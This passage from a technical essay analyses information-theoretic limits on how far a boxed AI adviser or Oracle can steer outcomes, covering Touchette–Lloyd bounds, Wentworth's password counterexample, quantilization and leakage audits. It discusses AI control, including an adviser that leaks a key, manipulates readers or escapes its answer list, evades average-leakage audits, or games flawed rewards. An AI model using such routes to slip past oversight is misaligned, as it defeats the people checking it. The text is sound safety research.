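In the last two rows of the flood table, one adviser saves every household and the other harms every household. Both remove the same amount of entropy and use one bit of information about the flood, so a ceiling on entropy reduction can't distinguish them.

The ceiling also does not depend on what is at stake. A customer who tosses a coin between tea and coffee faces one bit of uncertainty, and so does a cabinet that is equally likely to choose war or peace. An adviser that settles either choice removes one bit, so a one-bit limit on its answers is equally strict in both cases.

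An adviser can reverse which outcome is likely without changing the entropy. If a country has a 99.9% chance of remaining at peace, the entropy of "war or peace" is 0.011 bits. A message that changes this to a 99.9% chance of war leaves the entropy at 0.011 bits, so the reduction is zero. A message that raises the chance of war only to one half increases the entropy to 1 bit, so the reduction is negative. Both changes satisfy the inequality even when B and L are zero, because the inequality limits only how far entropy can fall.

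Sometimes an adviser's goal is to raise entropy. If a crowd always leaves a stadium by the same one of four exits, an adviser might prevent a crush by telling each person to pick an exit at random, which raises the entropy of each person's choice of exit from 0 to 2 bits. An adviser trying to disrupt an orderly payment system would also aim to raise entropy, and the theorem puts no limit on its success.

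Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that entropy is only one possible criterion. They also mention anti-control, in which an engineer deliberately destabilises or mixes a system, and minimising the divergence between the actual distribution of outcomes and a target distribution. If the target is peace, the divergence criterion would distinguish a likely peace from a likely war. It would still not measure how bad the war would be, so a bound that includes stakes has to bring in values separately.

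In their earlier paper, Touchette and Lloyd make the more limited claim that the ability to limit a system's entropy is necessary for controlling it, but not sufficient. That is reasonable for a thermostat or an autopilot, which has to hold a system near one state despite disturbances. It needn't be true for an adviser whose aim is to make one bad event more likely, as the example of the country at peace shows.

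### How finely to divide the outcomes

A quantity such as position has no natural smallest unit, so Touchette and Lloyd divide its range into cells of a chosen width before applying their definitions of control. Halving the cell width adds one bit to the entropy of an object that is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

Social outcomes allow even more choice in what to record. Suppose "leave" sends every household in the flood town to the same shelter. A record of how many households leave has an initial entropy of only 11 bits, since a million coin tosses nearly always give a total close to 500,000. A record of whether each household leaves has 10⁶ bits, and a record of which of 1,024 equally likely places each household sleeps in has 10⁷ bits. The order reduces each of these entropies to zero, so the reduction ranges from 11 to 10⁷ bits for the same evacuation.

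The choice between "leave" and "stay" carries at most 1 bit under all these descriptions, while the blind term ranges from about 20 bits to ten million. (For the count, the blind term is 20 bits rather than 11 because the most favourable starting distribution makes every total equally likely.) The answer's bit is therefore one part in 21 of the ceiling, or one part in ten million, depending on how the records are kept.

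The forecast adds nothing to the reduction in entropy if X' records where each household is and which flood came, instead of who comes to harm. An adviser that always sends "leave" produces an outcome with 1 bit of entropy, the kind of flood. An adviser that always sends the right instruction also produces an outcome with 1 bit, since the kind of flood now determines where everyone is. Both policies remove exactly 10⁶ bits, even though the second saves everyone. The inequality still holds, and the second policy's reduction is one bit below the bound.

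Even whether entropy rises can depend on how the system is described. Touchette and Lloyd point out that when a physical process preserves volumes in the space of possible states, entropy calculated from the full details stays constant, but entropy calculated from coarse cells usually rises, even without noise. The same history can therefore count as no change or as growing disorder that a controller has to counteract.

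An analyst could sensibly choose a description based on what matters, such as who comes to harm. The forecast counted as a full bit in the flood table because of this choice. But the analyst had to decide what was important before using any information theory, and the rescuer and the attacker still got the same score.

### Where the limit is the right one

The bound has these weaknesses, but it is unusually general. Touchette and Lloyd proved it without reference to any specific control system, so it applies to an adviser of any intelligence. A more capable adviser may choose much better among the 2ᴸ answers, but its answer still can't distinguish more than 2ᴸ cases.

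The bound I(X;A) ≤ L also holds whatever the adviser's motives, because the derivation is the same for any goal G, benign or hostile. Other safety arguments depend on motives. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual Oracle that earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic process scores it instead. Such a system has nothing to gain by manipulating readers, provided that it pursues only that reward.

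L does limit how finely an answer can fit the circumstances. Suppose a doctor asks an adviser for a dose and gives exactly that amount. The right dose for the patient is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 milligrams. The error, X', is the difference between the right dose and the dose given. B is zero, as it was for the off-centre pointer.

If the adviser can send three bits, it has eight doses to choose from. The entropy of the error must then be at least that of an error spread evenly over 100/8 = 12.5 milligrams. The adviser can reach this minimum by naming the middle of whichever eighth of the range contains the correct dose, and more medical knowledge would not reduce it further. With seven bits, the 12.5 milligrams in the bound falls to 0.78. A hospital could use this calculation to work out how many bits the adviser needs.

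The calculation would change if the doctor could use information of her own. Suppose the right dose is one milligram per kilogram of body weight. The adviser can then send the fixed instruction "weigh the patient and give one milligram per kilogram", and every patient gets the right dose. B is no longer zero, and the limit on how closely the adviser's answer can be tailored to the patient no longer limits how closely the treatment can be.

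A limit on fit also restricts how closely an adviser can tailor manipulation to each reader. An adviser with a five-bit answer has at most 32 different messages across all readers and situations, so it can't write a separate appeal for each of a thousand readers. The limit doesn't protect readers from a single message that works on nearly everyone, because the effect of such a message counts toward the blind term.

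The same limit can make honest advice less precise. To choose freely which of 100 districts should evacuate, an adviser needs 100 bits, one for each district. With one bit, it can only choose between two prepared plans, such as warning all the districts or none. An adviser that knew exactly where a fire was heading might then have to send a warning to everyone, as Los Angeles County did by mistake.

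Confidentiality is the clearest case for counting bits, because it does not involve B. Suppose an adviser has seen a randomly chosen 128-bit encryption key and may give one ten-bit answer. Even if the adviser is trying to leak the key, a reader with no other information about it still faces at least 118 bits of uncertainty on average after seeing the answer.

L is therefore the right limit for judging how much of its knowledge about the present case the adviser can reveal, how many cases its answers can distinguish, or how closely those answers can be tailored. The damage an answer could lead to depends more on the content of the permitted answers than on their number, so L is the wrong limit for judging it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a list that its designers have checked, and its safety depends on the list containing no answer that would lead to its escape.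 A checked list restricts B by removing the messages to which readers would respond badly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that one way to construct the list is to estimate the size K of the smallest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The Touchette–Lloyd bound doesn't give a value for K, which depends on what readers would do with each message. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn most strongly against questions where the Oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. For example, in a town that obeys every broadcast, a single bit is enough to order an evacuation that would otherwise be unlikely.

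## Testing whether one observed bit buys one bit of control

Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "a zero sum game", because each bit that a controller gathers lets it lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could. In 2023 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured that a similar limit applies to steering, so that a system which observes N more bits about its environment can perform at most N more bits of optimization. The conjecture is false, and Wentworth himself published a counterexample. Had it been true, limiting what an adviser could observe would also have limited how much the observations could add to its steering.

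### Measuring how far a goal determines an outcome

Entropy reduction gave the rescuer and the attacker in the flood town the same score because it ignores what the adviser is trying to do. Wentworth's measure brings in the goal. Imagine giving the adviser a goal G, drawn at random and independently of the state of the world, and letting it answer as well as it can. An observer then looks at the outcome X' and tries to work out which goal the adviser had. The more the outcome reveals about the goal, the more the adviser has steered. The measure is

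C_sighted = max over p(a|g,o) of I(G;X')

C_blind is the same maximum over policies p(a|g), which ignore the observation O. Wentworth takes G to be an arbitrarily long string of fair coin tosses, so there are always enough possible goals. His conjecture is then

C_sighted − C_blind ≤ H(O)

This has the form of a channel capacity, with the goal as the message and the unknown parts of the world as noise. C_blind is the ordinary capacity from A to X', also called empowerment. In the sighted case, the goal selects a rule that gives an answer for each possible observation, and C_sighted is the largest mutual information between that rule and the outcome. Jafar recounts in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* that Shannon found a formula of this kind for a transmitter that knows the current state of a noisy line.

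Wentworth's first example fits the conjecture. The outcome is the exclusive or (XOR) of the observation and the answer, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. This is the earlier example of the coin on the table, with "turn it over" as 1 and "leave it" as 0. C_blind is 0 and C_sighted is 1, so observing one bit adds one bit of control.

### A password and a parity rule

In Wentworth's counterexample, a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The adviser answers with a guess at the password and a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong.

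An adviser that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its capacity is about

2⁻⁵⁰ × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits

or roughly 2⁻³⁰. An adviser that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits. Fifty observed bits have added almost a million bits of control, when the conjecture allows fifty.

The gain comes mostly from the last few digits, since each further digit doubles the chance of a correct guess.

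| Password digits known | Chance of a correct guess | Capacity in bits, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30 | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.95 |
| 35 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 31 |
| 36 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 61 |
| 49 | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The conjecture holds for an adviser that knows up to 35 digits and fails for one that knows 36 or more. Someone who tested it only on advisers with partial knowledge could easily have concluded that it was true.

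One observed bit can also give more than one bit of control. Jafar had proved this years earlier with a channel that passes only even numbers or only odd ones, depending on a coin toss. Suppose the funding agency with 1,024 proposals tosses a coin to choose between two committees. One can fund only even-numbered proposals and the other only odd-numbered ones. If the adviser names a proposal that the chosen committee can't fund, nobody gets a grant.

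An adviser that doesn't know which committee is sitting wastes half its recommendations, so its capacity is half of ten bits, or 5 bits. If it knows, it can get any of 512 proposals funded, or deliberately name an ineligible one so that none is. That makes 513 possible results, and log₂ 513 is 9.003 bits. The observed bit has added four bits of control. With 2N proposals, the two capacities are

C_blind = ½ log₂ N + ½

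C_sighted = log₂ (N + 1)

so the gain grows without limit as N increases, while the observation remains a single bit.

The informed adviser reaches the maximum with goals such as "fund whichever of proposals 6 and 7 is eligible". It cannot always get a particular proposal funded. If the even committee is sitting, for example, nothing it says will get proposal 7 funded. C_sighted therefore measures how many goals the adviser could serve distinguishably if its goals happened to suit its powers.

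Other observations add no capacity. In another of Jafar's examples, a random switch determines whether the transmitter's symbol or a random one is sent. Knowing the switch's current position doesn't increase capacity, because the transmitter's choice has no effect when the switch selects the random symbol. Similarly, an adviser gains nothing by this measure from knowing which days the agency will ignore it. A complete record of earlier committees wouldn't help either if the agency tossed a fresh coin each time.

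People discussing Wentworth's question also considered a channel that deletes either all the 0s or all the 1s from a message. Knowing which digit will be deleted doesn't let the sender convey any more, though it had seemed valuable. A sender who doesn't know can transmit a number n as n ones followed by enough zeros to reach a fixed length. The receiver can then work out n by counting the digits that survive.

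### How much an observation can add

One observed bit can raise the capacity only by a limited amount. After the parity example, some participants in the discussion expected the limit to be roughly a doubling, plus a small term to cover cases like the coin, while others saw no reason for any limit. The limit follows from another theorem of Jafar's, which says that information given to the receiver, instead of the transmitter, can raise the capacity by no more than that information's entropy. One bit given to the receiver therefore adds at most one bit of capacity. In Wentworth's measure, the receiver is the imagined observer who tries to infer the goal.

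Let C(o) be the capacity when both the adviser and this observer know that O = o. Telling the observer the value of O can't reduce what the outcome reveals, so

C_sighted ≤ Σ p(o) C(o)

A blind adviser can pick one value o and answer as if it were the true one. It is right with probability p(o), so an observer who knew O would learn at least p(o) C(o) bits about the goal on average. Taking O away from the observer costs at most H(O) bits, by Jafar's theorem. Therefore

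C_blind ≥ p(o) C(o) − H(O)

This holds for every o. Moving H(O) to the other side and adding up over the K possible observations gives

C_sighted ≤ K × (C_blind + H(O))

For one fair bit, the ceiling is 2 × C_blind + 2. This gives 2 bits for the coin, where the true value is 1, and 12 bits for the funding agency, where the true value is 9.003. For a 50-bit password, K is 2⁵⁰ and the ceiling is about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits, far more than the channel can carry. A limit on observations therefore caps the gain in control, but the cap grows exponentially with the number of bits observed and soon becomes too loose to be useful.

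### The password example as entropy reduction

The password example also seems to violate the Touchette–Lloyd bound, which allows only one bit of control per observed bit. In Wentworth's version, a wrong guess sets the outcome to zero. If the channel leads to a file of a million random bits, a blind adviser could then remove all the file's entropy just by guessing wrong, despite having almost no control over its contents. To test the bound, suppose instead that a wrong guess leaves the file unchanged. The two capacities are still about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁶ bits.

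The state X now consists of the password and the file, with a total entropy of 1,000,050 bits. A blind adviser that always gives the same guess and message overwrites the file with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, which reduces the entropy by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. An adviser that knows the password overwrites the file every time and removes 10⁶ bits of entropy. If it always sends the same message, only the password in its answer varies, so I(X;A) is 50 bits.

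Adding those 50 bits to the blind adviser's 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives a total far below a million. But the blind term B covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is already known. B is therefore 10⁶ bits, and the bound becomes

10⁶ ≤ 10⁶ + 50

For someone deciding whether to let an adviser see the password, the difference that matters is between 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁶ bits, and the theorem puts no useful limit on it.

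One bit of information removes at most one bit of entropy when every available action only rearranges the possible states, as with the coin. Overwriting a file merges many states into one, which is why using the password can remove many more bits of entropy than the password contains.

The two measures differ again if the adviser sends only the 50-bit password and the computer responds by clearing the file. A correct password still removes a million bits of entropy. But the adviser can choose only between clearing the file and leaving it alone, so it has 1 bit of control by Wentworth's measure.

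### Answer length as a cap on choice

A limit on what the adviser sends does survive these counterexamples. It requires that the goal be independent of the state of the world and affect the outcome only through the answer. The proof starts by giving the observer O as well as X', which can only help:

I(G;X') ≤ I(G;X',O) = I(G;O) + I(G;X'|O)

I(G;O) is zero because the goal is independent of what the adviser sees. Once O is fixed, the goal can influence X' only by changing A, so the data-processing inequality gives I(G;X'|O) ≤ I(G;A|O). Conditional mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answer, and for an answer of L bits

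I(G;X') ≤ I(G;A|O) ≤ H(A) ≤ L

The adviser's goal can determine at most L bits of the outcome, however much the adviser observes. If the adviser must always be able to achieve every goal on a list, and each goal requires a different outcome, the list can have at most 2ᴸ goals. The informed adviser at the funding agency reaches 9.003 bits against a limit of 10. In the password example, the answer has 1,000,050 bits. The password takes up 50 of them and doesn't depend on the goal, which leaves a million bits that can.

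Conditioning on O in the middle term matters. In the coin example, the adviser says "turn it over" when its goal is heads and the coin shows tails, or the reverse. Each answer is as likely under one goal as under the other, so I(G;A) is zero even though the adviser has complete control of the coin. An auditor who reads only the answers learns nothing about the goal, but one who also sees the coin before the advice can identify the goal from a single answer.

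An adviser that gives one of 1,024 answers exerts at most 10 bits of control through that choice, however much it observes. One argument in the discussion seemed to allow more because it counted deterministic policies, which assign an answer to each possible observation. With one possible observation there are 1,024 policies, which take 10 bits to specify. With two there are 1,024², which take 20 bits, and each further observed bit doubles the number of bits needed. But the adviser sees only one thing in any one case, and the extra bits specify what it would have said if it had seen something else.

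The number of bits an adviser sends therefore limits how many outcomes it can choose among, but observing more bits can greatly increase how many of those choices work.

### Locks and what they cost

One participant in the discussion felt that the password was a cheat. A lock gives much control to anyone with a small key because somebody built it that way. If the whole world worked like that, a short formula or gesture could have enormous effects, as in magic. The participant thought some version of Wentworth's conjecture might still hold for physical systems, in which information is never destroyed.

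The same participant tested this idea in a follow-up, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023). It models the world as a string of bits that changes by a fixed, reversible rule, so every earlier state can be recovered from a later one. The adviser knows one region of the string, can set the bits in another, and tries to get chosen values into a target region. The rule is a list of simple operations, each specifying the positions of the bits it acts on.

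Copying a message over the file would destroy the file's old contents, so the lock has to swap the two. The file's original million bits end up where the message was. This makes the file more predictable and the other region less so, but the entropy of the whole string doesn't change. The simplest lock uses two extra bits that start in known states and three applications of a common reversible operation that swaps two bits if a third is 1. Using the lock leaves the two extra bits unpredictable, and dr s compares them to fuel.

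A million bits of this disorder correspond to only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at room temperature, by the conversion between entropy and heat that Touchette and Lloyd use. Thermodynamics therefore puts no practical limit on what a password can unlock.

Knowing the rule takes more information. In a world of 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, specifying one position takes 30 bits. The three operations of the simplest lock involve nine positions, so describing them takes 270 bits, yet the lock only moves one bit into place. With a more powerful operation that needs four positions for each bit swapped, a lock for a million-bit message takes 120 million bits to describe. Written out like this, knowledge of the rules always exceeds the control it gives. But the description is very repetitive, and it shrinks to about 140 bits if it includes only where the swapping starts and how many times to repeat it.

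Ignorance of some of the rules has a gradual cost. If the adviser doesn't know a fraction u of the operations, then the number of bits it can still rely on after t operations in a world of N bits is

n(t) = n(0) e^(−ut/N)

An adviser that doesn't know 1% of the operations loses track of about 1% of its bits by the time the world has performed as many operations as the world has bits. After 100 times as many operations, the adviser has lost track of 63%.

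dr s had set out to overturn Wentworth's counterexample and concludes that it stands. Even in a reversible world, there is no fixed limit on how much control one observed bit can unlock, provided that the world is already arranged to allow it. A commenter objected that someone who steals the 40-bit login of a rich player in an online game can use the player's wealth only because they already know the game, and that this knowledge should count too. dr s agrees that the game's full source code plus the password would contain more bits than the control gained, but points out that the thief doesn't need to know the source code.

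Whether locks are rare in nature remains open, though any institution that uses passwords and authorisation codes contains some. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) proves a bound on how probable regulators are, but the bound doesn't show that locks in particular are improbable. The paper measures regulation by Δ, the number of bits by which a regulator shortens the shortest program that reproduces the system's output. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the information that their programs share. For the password, M is about 50 and Δ about a million, so the probability is minute. But much of this penalty comes from the length of the world's own program, which has to contain a million random bits. A world with an unlocked file and a simple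 "clear" button would be penalised just as heavily.

### Knowing the state and knowing the laws

Another participant in the discussion gave examples that did not involve a deliberately built lock. Maxwell's equations fit on a few lines and make electronics possible. The Haber process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and knowing which catalyst to use in it lets a chemist produce large amounts of fertiliser and explosives.

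dr s replied that this is knowledge of the world's laws, while Wentworth's O is knowledge of its state. To run the Haber process, a chemist also needs to know that a particular tank contains hydrogen of a certain purity, and the amount of such knowledge grows roughly with the output. The catalyst is the same for every tank. Laws can be stated briefly because they hold everywhere, so a few bits about them apply to any number of states.

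I(X;A) and H(O) measure knowledge of the state. The laws are in p(x'|x,a), which Wentworth takes as given when looking for the best policy, as do Touchette and Lloyd. That is why the vaccine recipe added nothing to I(X;A).

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much someone learns about the laws of a world from being told which policy is best for a given goal. The world has n states and m possible actions in each, and the agent always sees the current state. The laws are a table of probabilities for where each action leads. This table is unknown, and the paper initially treats all possible tables as equally likely. A goal is any reward that differs between at least two states.

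The agent has mⁿ deterministic policies to choose from. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state gives another table that was equally likely, and swaps the corresponding actions in the best policy. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds, and ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, so the policy contains exactly

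n log₂ m bits

about the laws. An adviser that can meet 100 different situations and has 1,024 answers in each needs a policy with 1,000 bits of such information. No single answer carries more than 10 bits.

The figure depends on treating the table's entries as unrelated. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to other starting assumptions that don't favour any action over another. In a world with regular laws, one short rule can determine many entries, so the best policy may contain far fewer than n log₂ m bits about them. That makes this knowledge easier to acquire and harder to keep from an adviser. Withholding every document about the present case reduces O, but an adviser trained on chemistry textbooks can still recommend the right catalyst.

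## Bounding the probability and value of a chosen outcome

Entropy and capacity describe the whole spread of outcomes. But someone deciding how much to rely on an adviser often cares about one event, such as a laboratory accident or a run on a bank, and wants to know how much more likely the adviser could make it. Two bounds address this, and their proofs only require adding up cases.

Let E be the event, and let P(E|x,a) be its probability when the world is in state x and the adviser gives answer a. As before, this probability accounts for how the reader responds.

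### Counting answers and counting observations

In state x, an adviser that wants E can do no better than give the answer with the highest P(E|x,a). The highest of M non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum, which is M times their average:

max over a of P(E|x,a) ≤ Σₐ P(E|x,a) = M × (average of P(E|x,a) over the M answers)

Averaging over the states gives

P(E) ≤ M × r

Here r is the probability of E if the answer were picked uniformly at random from the M possible answers. An adviser that can only say "yes" or "no" can make an event at most twice as likely as it would be if a fair coin picked the answer. With ten-bit answers, the maximum factor is 1,024. The bound holds even if the adviser knows everything about the world, and whatever its goal.

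The other bound limits what the adviser sees. Suppose its observation O has K = 2ᵏ possible values, and it gives answer a(o) after seeing o. Let b be the probability of E under the best blind policy. For each o, the event "O = o and E happens" has the same probability as it would if the adviser always answered a(o). That probability is at most b, because always answering a(o) is a blind policy. Adding up the K cases gives

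P(E) ≤ K × b = 2ᵏ × b

The 50-bit password example meets this bound exactly, because each known bit doubles the adviser's chance of opening the lock. The baseline b is easier to interpret than the Touchette–Lloyd blind term B, because b uses the starting distribution the adviser actually faces.

### When the ceiling reaches certainty

Once M × r reaches 1, it no longer limits the event's probability. For an event with a baseline probability of one in a billion, a ten-bit answer can raise the probability to at most about one in a million, and a twenty-bit answer to at most about one in a thousand. The bound reaches 1 at log₂ 10⁹ = 29.9 bits, so it places no limit on a 30-bit answer, and two tokens of free text can carry 33 bits.

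A baseline that low is hard to establish. M × r equals the sum, over all permitted answers, of the probability of E if the adviser always gave that answer. If any single answer would make E certain, the sum is at least 1, however short the list. In the earlier example of a reader who takes a drastic step whenever the answer is "yes", r is one half and the bound allows certainty. Claiming a baseline of one in a billion for 1,024 answers means claiming that no answer on the list would cause E with a probability above about one in a million, which somebody has to establish by studying the answers and the reader.

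Choosing uniformly among all possible texts is a poor baseline for free text. Nearly all strings of 500 random tokens are gibberish, so r may be tiny, but M is about 10²⁵⁰⁰. Comparing the adviser with ordinary writing is more informative. Suppose people write 1,024 drafts independently, and the adviser only chooses which one the reader sees. By the same calculation, E is at most 1,024 times as likely as it would be if the reader saw one such draft at random.

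### Quantilization

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent whose decision rule includes a limit of this kind. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f of the distribution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, calls this quantilization. When f is 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of acting from the base distribution, and when f is 0.01, it is at most 100 times.

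Carey (2019) proves the inequality behind this guarantee in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* A quantilizer multiplies the base probability of each top-ranked action by 1/f, gives an action on the borderline whatever probability remains, and never takes the low-ranked ones. It therefore takes any action a with probability at most base(a)/f. Summing over actions gives P(E) ≤ r/f, where r is now the probability of E under the base distribution. If people would cause an accident once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would cause it at most once in ten million.

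The factor 1/f plays the same role as M, so a 0.01-quantilizer has as much freedom as an answer of log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. The two also perform roughly alike. If a numbered list contains a few times 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution, at least one will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a maximiser limited to slightly more than n bits can identify it by its number. Limiting the answer to n bits and quantilizing at 2⁻ⁿ therefore achieve similar results, so anyone who distrusts one has some reason to distrust the other, and a quantilizer is safer only to the extent that its base distribution is safer.

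No other policy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a policy chose some action a with probability above base(a)/f, its expected cost would exceed the limit when only that action had a cost. The best policy under this cap gives the top-ranked actions the maximum probability allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

The guarantee applies to quantities that can't be negative, such as probabilities and numbers of casualties, but not to net benefits. If ordinary actions often have large remote consequences, and the good ones roughly cancel the bad, a quantilizer with a flawed utility function might select the actions that do harm and leave out those that do good. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games. Two separate choices, each from the top eighth,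 can make a harmful combination 64 times as likely.

Carey treats the designer's real objective as the sum of a stated reward and an unstated one. If the unstated part is never positive and lowers human demonstrators' average reward by at most one unit, it lowers a quantilizer's by at most 1/f units, and no other policy has a better guarantee. If the unstated part can be arbitrarily large in both directions, quantilizing has no guarantee and plain imitation has the best one.

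Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. The stated reward was how far right a car stood, how far a hopping robot leaned forward, or a pinball score that a player could inflate by trapping the ball between bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these rewards exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the real objective. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests the theorem is a weak guide to practice.

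*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Taylor's work among methods that limit how strongly an agent optimises. According to the paper, such methods would probably reduce performance too much to be worth using, because they restrict all of the agent's planning, including harmless planning.

A more common practice is to keep an agent near a familiar base policy. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), this is how developers fine-tune large language models with reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Limiting this average is a much weaker constraint than limiting the ratio for every action, as a quantilizer does.

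### Average information is a weaker limit

Mutual information is an average of the same kind. To see how much it allows, we can compare the adviser with an unlinked version that gives each answer just as often but regardless of the state of the world. One could build this version by shuffling a long record of the adviser's answers among the cases. Let p be the probability of E with the real adviser and q the probability with the unlinked one.

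The divergence between the two joint distributions of state and answer is exactly I(X;A). The world then responds to a given state and answer in the same way in both cases, and identical processing can't increase a divergence. Therefore

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left-hand side is at least p log₂(1/q) − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin with probability p of heads. Since h(p) is at most 1 bit,

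p ≤ (I + 1)/log₂(1/q)

Suppose an adviser knows the 50-bit password 2% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Its answers carry an average of 0.02 × 50 − h(0.02) = 0.86 bits about the password, and it opens the lock 2% of the time. The simplified bound allows a success rate of up to 3.7%, while the longer inequality gives a limit of exactly 2%. An adviser with no information about the password would succeed with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so an average of less than one bit makes success about 22 trillion times as likely.

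If the adviser could see only one bit in total, it could at most double its chances. The table compares the two kinds of limit for a secret code when all codes are equally likely.

| Number of possible codes | Blind guess | At most one bit seen each time | One bit of information on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 16.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 6.8% |
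| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 500 million | 4.2% |
| 2⁵⁰ | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 1 in 2⁴⁹ | 2.3% |

An adviser achieves the figures in the last column by naming the right code that often and a random wrong code otherwise. The figures fall slowly as the code gets longer because the adviser can concentrate its information in a few answers. An audit of average leakage could therefore find less than one bit per answer even if the adviser sometimes reveals the whole code.

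The same arithmetic applies to the adviser's goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) treats the goal given to an agent as a message and the resulting state as what a receiver sees. If there are N equally likely goals and the agent achieves the one it is given with probability s, then

I(G;X') ≥ log₂ N − h(s) − (1 − s) log₂(N − 1)

For a million goals and 10 bits of information, this permits a success rate of 55%. But if the adviser has exactly 1,024 answers and each goal requires a different outcome, its average success rate can't exceed 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. An adviser whose answers have 10 bits of entropy but no limit on their number could do far better by naming the goal 45% of the time and sending a blank otherwise.

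### From probability to value

To bound value, suppose the outcome has a utility, in money or lives, and let D be the difference between the best and worst possible utilities. The average utility with the real adviser can differ from that with the unlinked one by at most D times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, which *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses to show that similar policies have similar mutual information, limits this distance to the square root of half the divergence. It follows that

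gain in average utility ≤ D × √(I/2)

with I in natural units, or nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so an adviser with one bit of information can gain at most 0.59 D.

In a simple game, an adviser sees the result of a fair coin toss and tells the reader which side to bet on. The reader wins D if the bet is right and nothing otherwise. The reader always wins with this advice and wins half the time with advice unrelated to the toss, so one bit of information raises the average winnings by 0.5 D. Other games come closer to the ceiling. For example, if three options are equally likely to be right, an adviser that names the right one 89.6% of the time also conveys one bit, and this raises the average winnings by 0.56 D.

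The earlier flood warning example has the same structure as the coin game, but with a million households at stake. Warnings that do not depend on the kind of flood leave 500,000 households in harm's way on average, so the table shows how many more households are saved than with such warnings.

| Warnings that are right | Information in the warning | Extra households saved | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
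| 55.9% | 0.01 bits | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| 68.4% | 0.1 bits | 184,000 | 186,000 |
| 89% | 0.5 bits | 390,000 | 416,000 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 500,000 | 589,000 |

A hundredth of a bit gives about 12% of the benefit of a full bit, because the ceiling rises with the square root of the information. A small leak is therefore worth more per bit than a large one. The ceiling reaches D at 2.9 bits, and above that it rules nothing out.

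The ceiling also grows in proportion to the stakes. For a bet with a range of £2, one bit can gain at most £1.18. If the outcomes range from no deaths to 100,000, the same bit can save at most about 59,000 lives. The bound also covers losses, such as those from deliberately wrong flood warnings, because total variation distance is the same in both directions.

An analyst who knows the utility of every answer in every state can compute the exact ceiling. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) does this by charging the agent for information. In this report's letters, the best policy satisfies

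p(a|x) ∝ p(a) e^(β U(a,x))

where U(a,x) is the utility of answer a in state x, and p(a) is the overall frequency of that answer. The price of one nat of information is 1/β units of utility. Since each side of the formula depends on the other, the calculation alternates between them until they agree.

As β approaches zero, the penalty on information grows until the agent stops using it and gives the same response in every state. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) points out that the agent still chooses the response with the highest expected utility. D√(I/2) limits only the value an adviser adds by fitting its answers to the circumstances, not the value of that fixed response.

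All these figures are upper limits, and better information can even make outcomes worse. In theory, an extra observation never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it optimally. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails when someone else acts on the data by their own rules, as when a regulator applies a fixed test to a company's drug trial. For example, if a clinic operates on every lump that a scan reveals, a more sensitive scanner that mostly finds additional harmless lumps would lead to more needless operations. An adviser also leaves the decision to someone else, so a well-meaning adviser can't assume that a more informative answer will help.

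### Measuring distance from a goal

A theorem from August 2026 extends the Touchette–Lloyd result to an adviser with a particular target. It replaces entropy with the divergence between a goal distribution g, which gives the desired probability of each outcome, and the outcomes that the adviser actually produces. The loss is

loss = average over x of D(g ‖ P(X'|x))

If the goal is only for E to happen, this is the average of log₂(1/P(E|x)). It is zero when E is certain in every state, and infinite if E is impossible in even one state that can occur.

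The baseline is the unlinked version of the same policy, facing the same starting distribution. An analyst can also let the baseline use some of the available information, in which case the theorem concerns only what the adviser knows beyond that. In the simplest case, where the baseline uses none,

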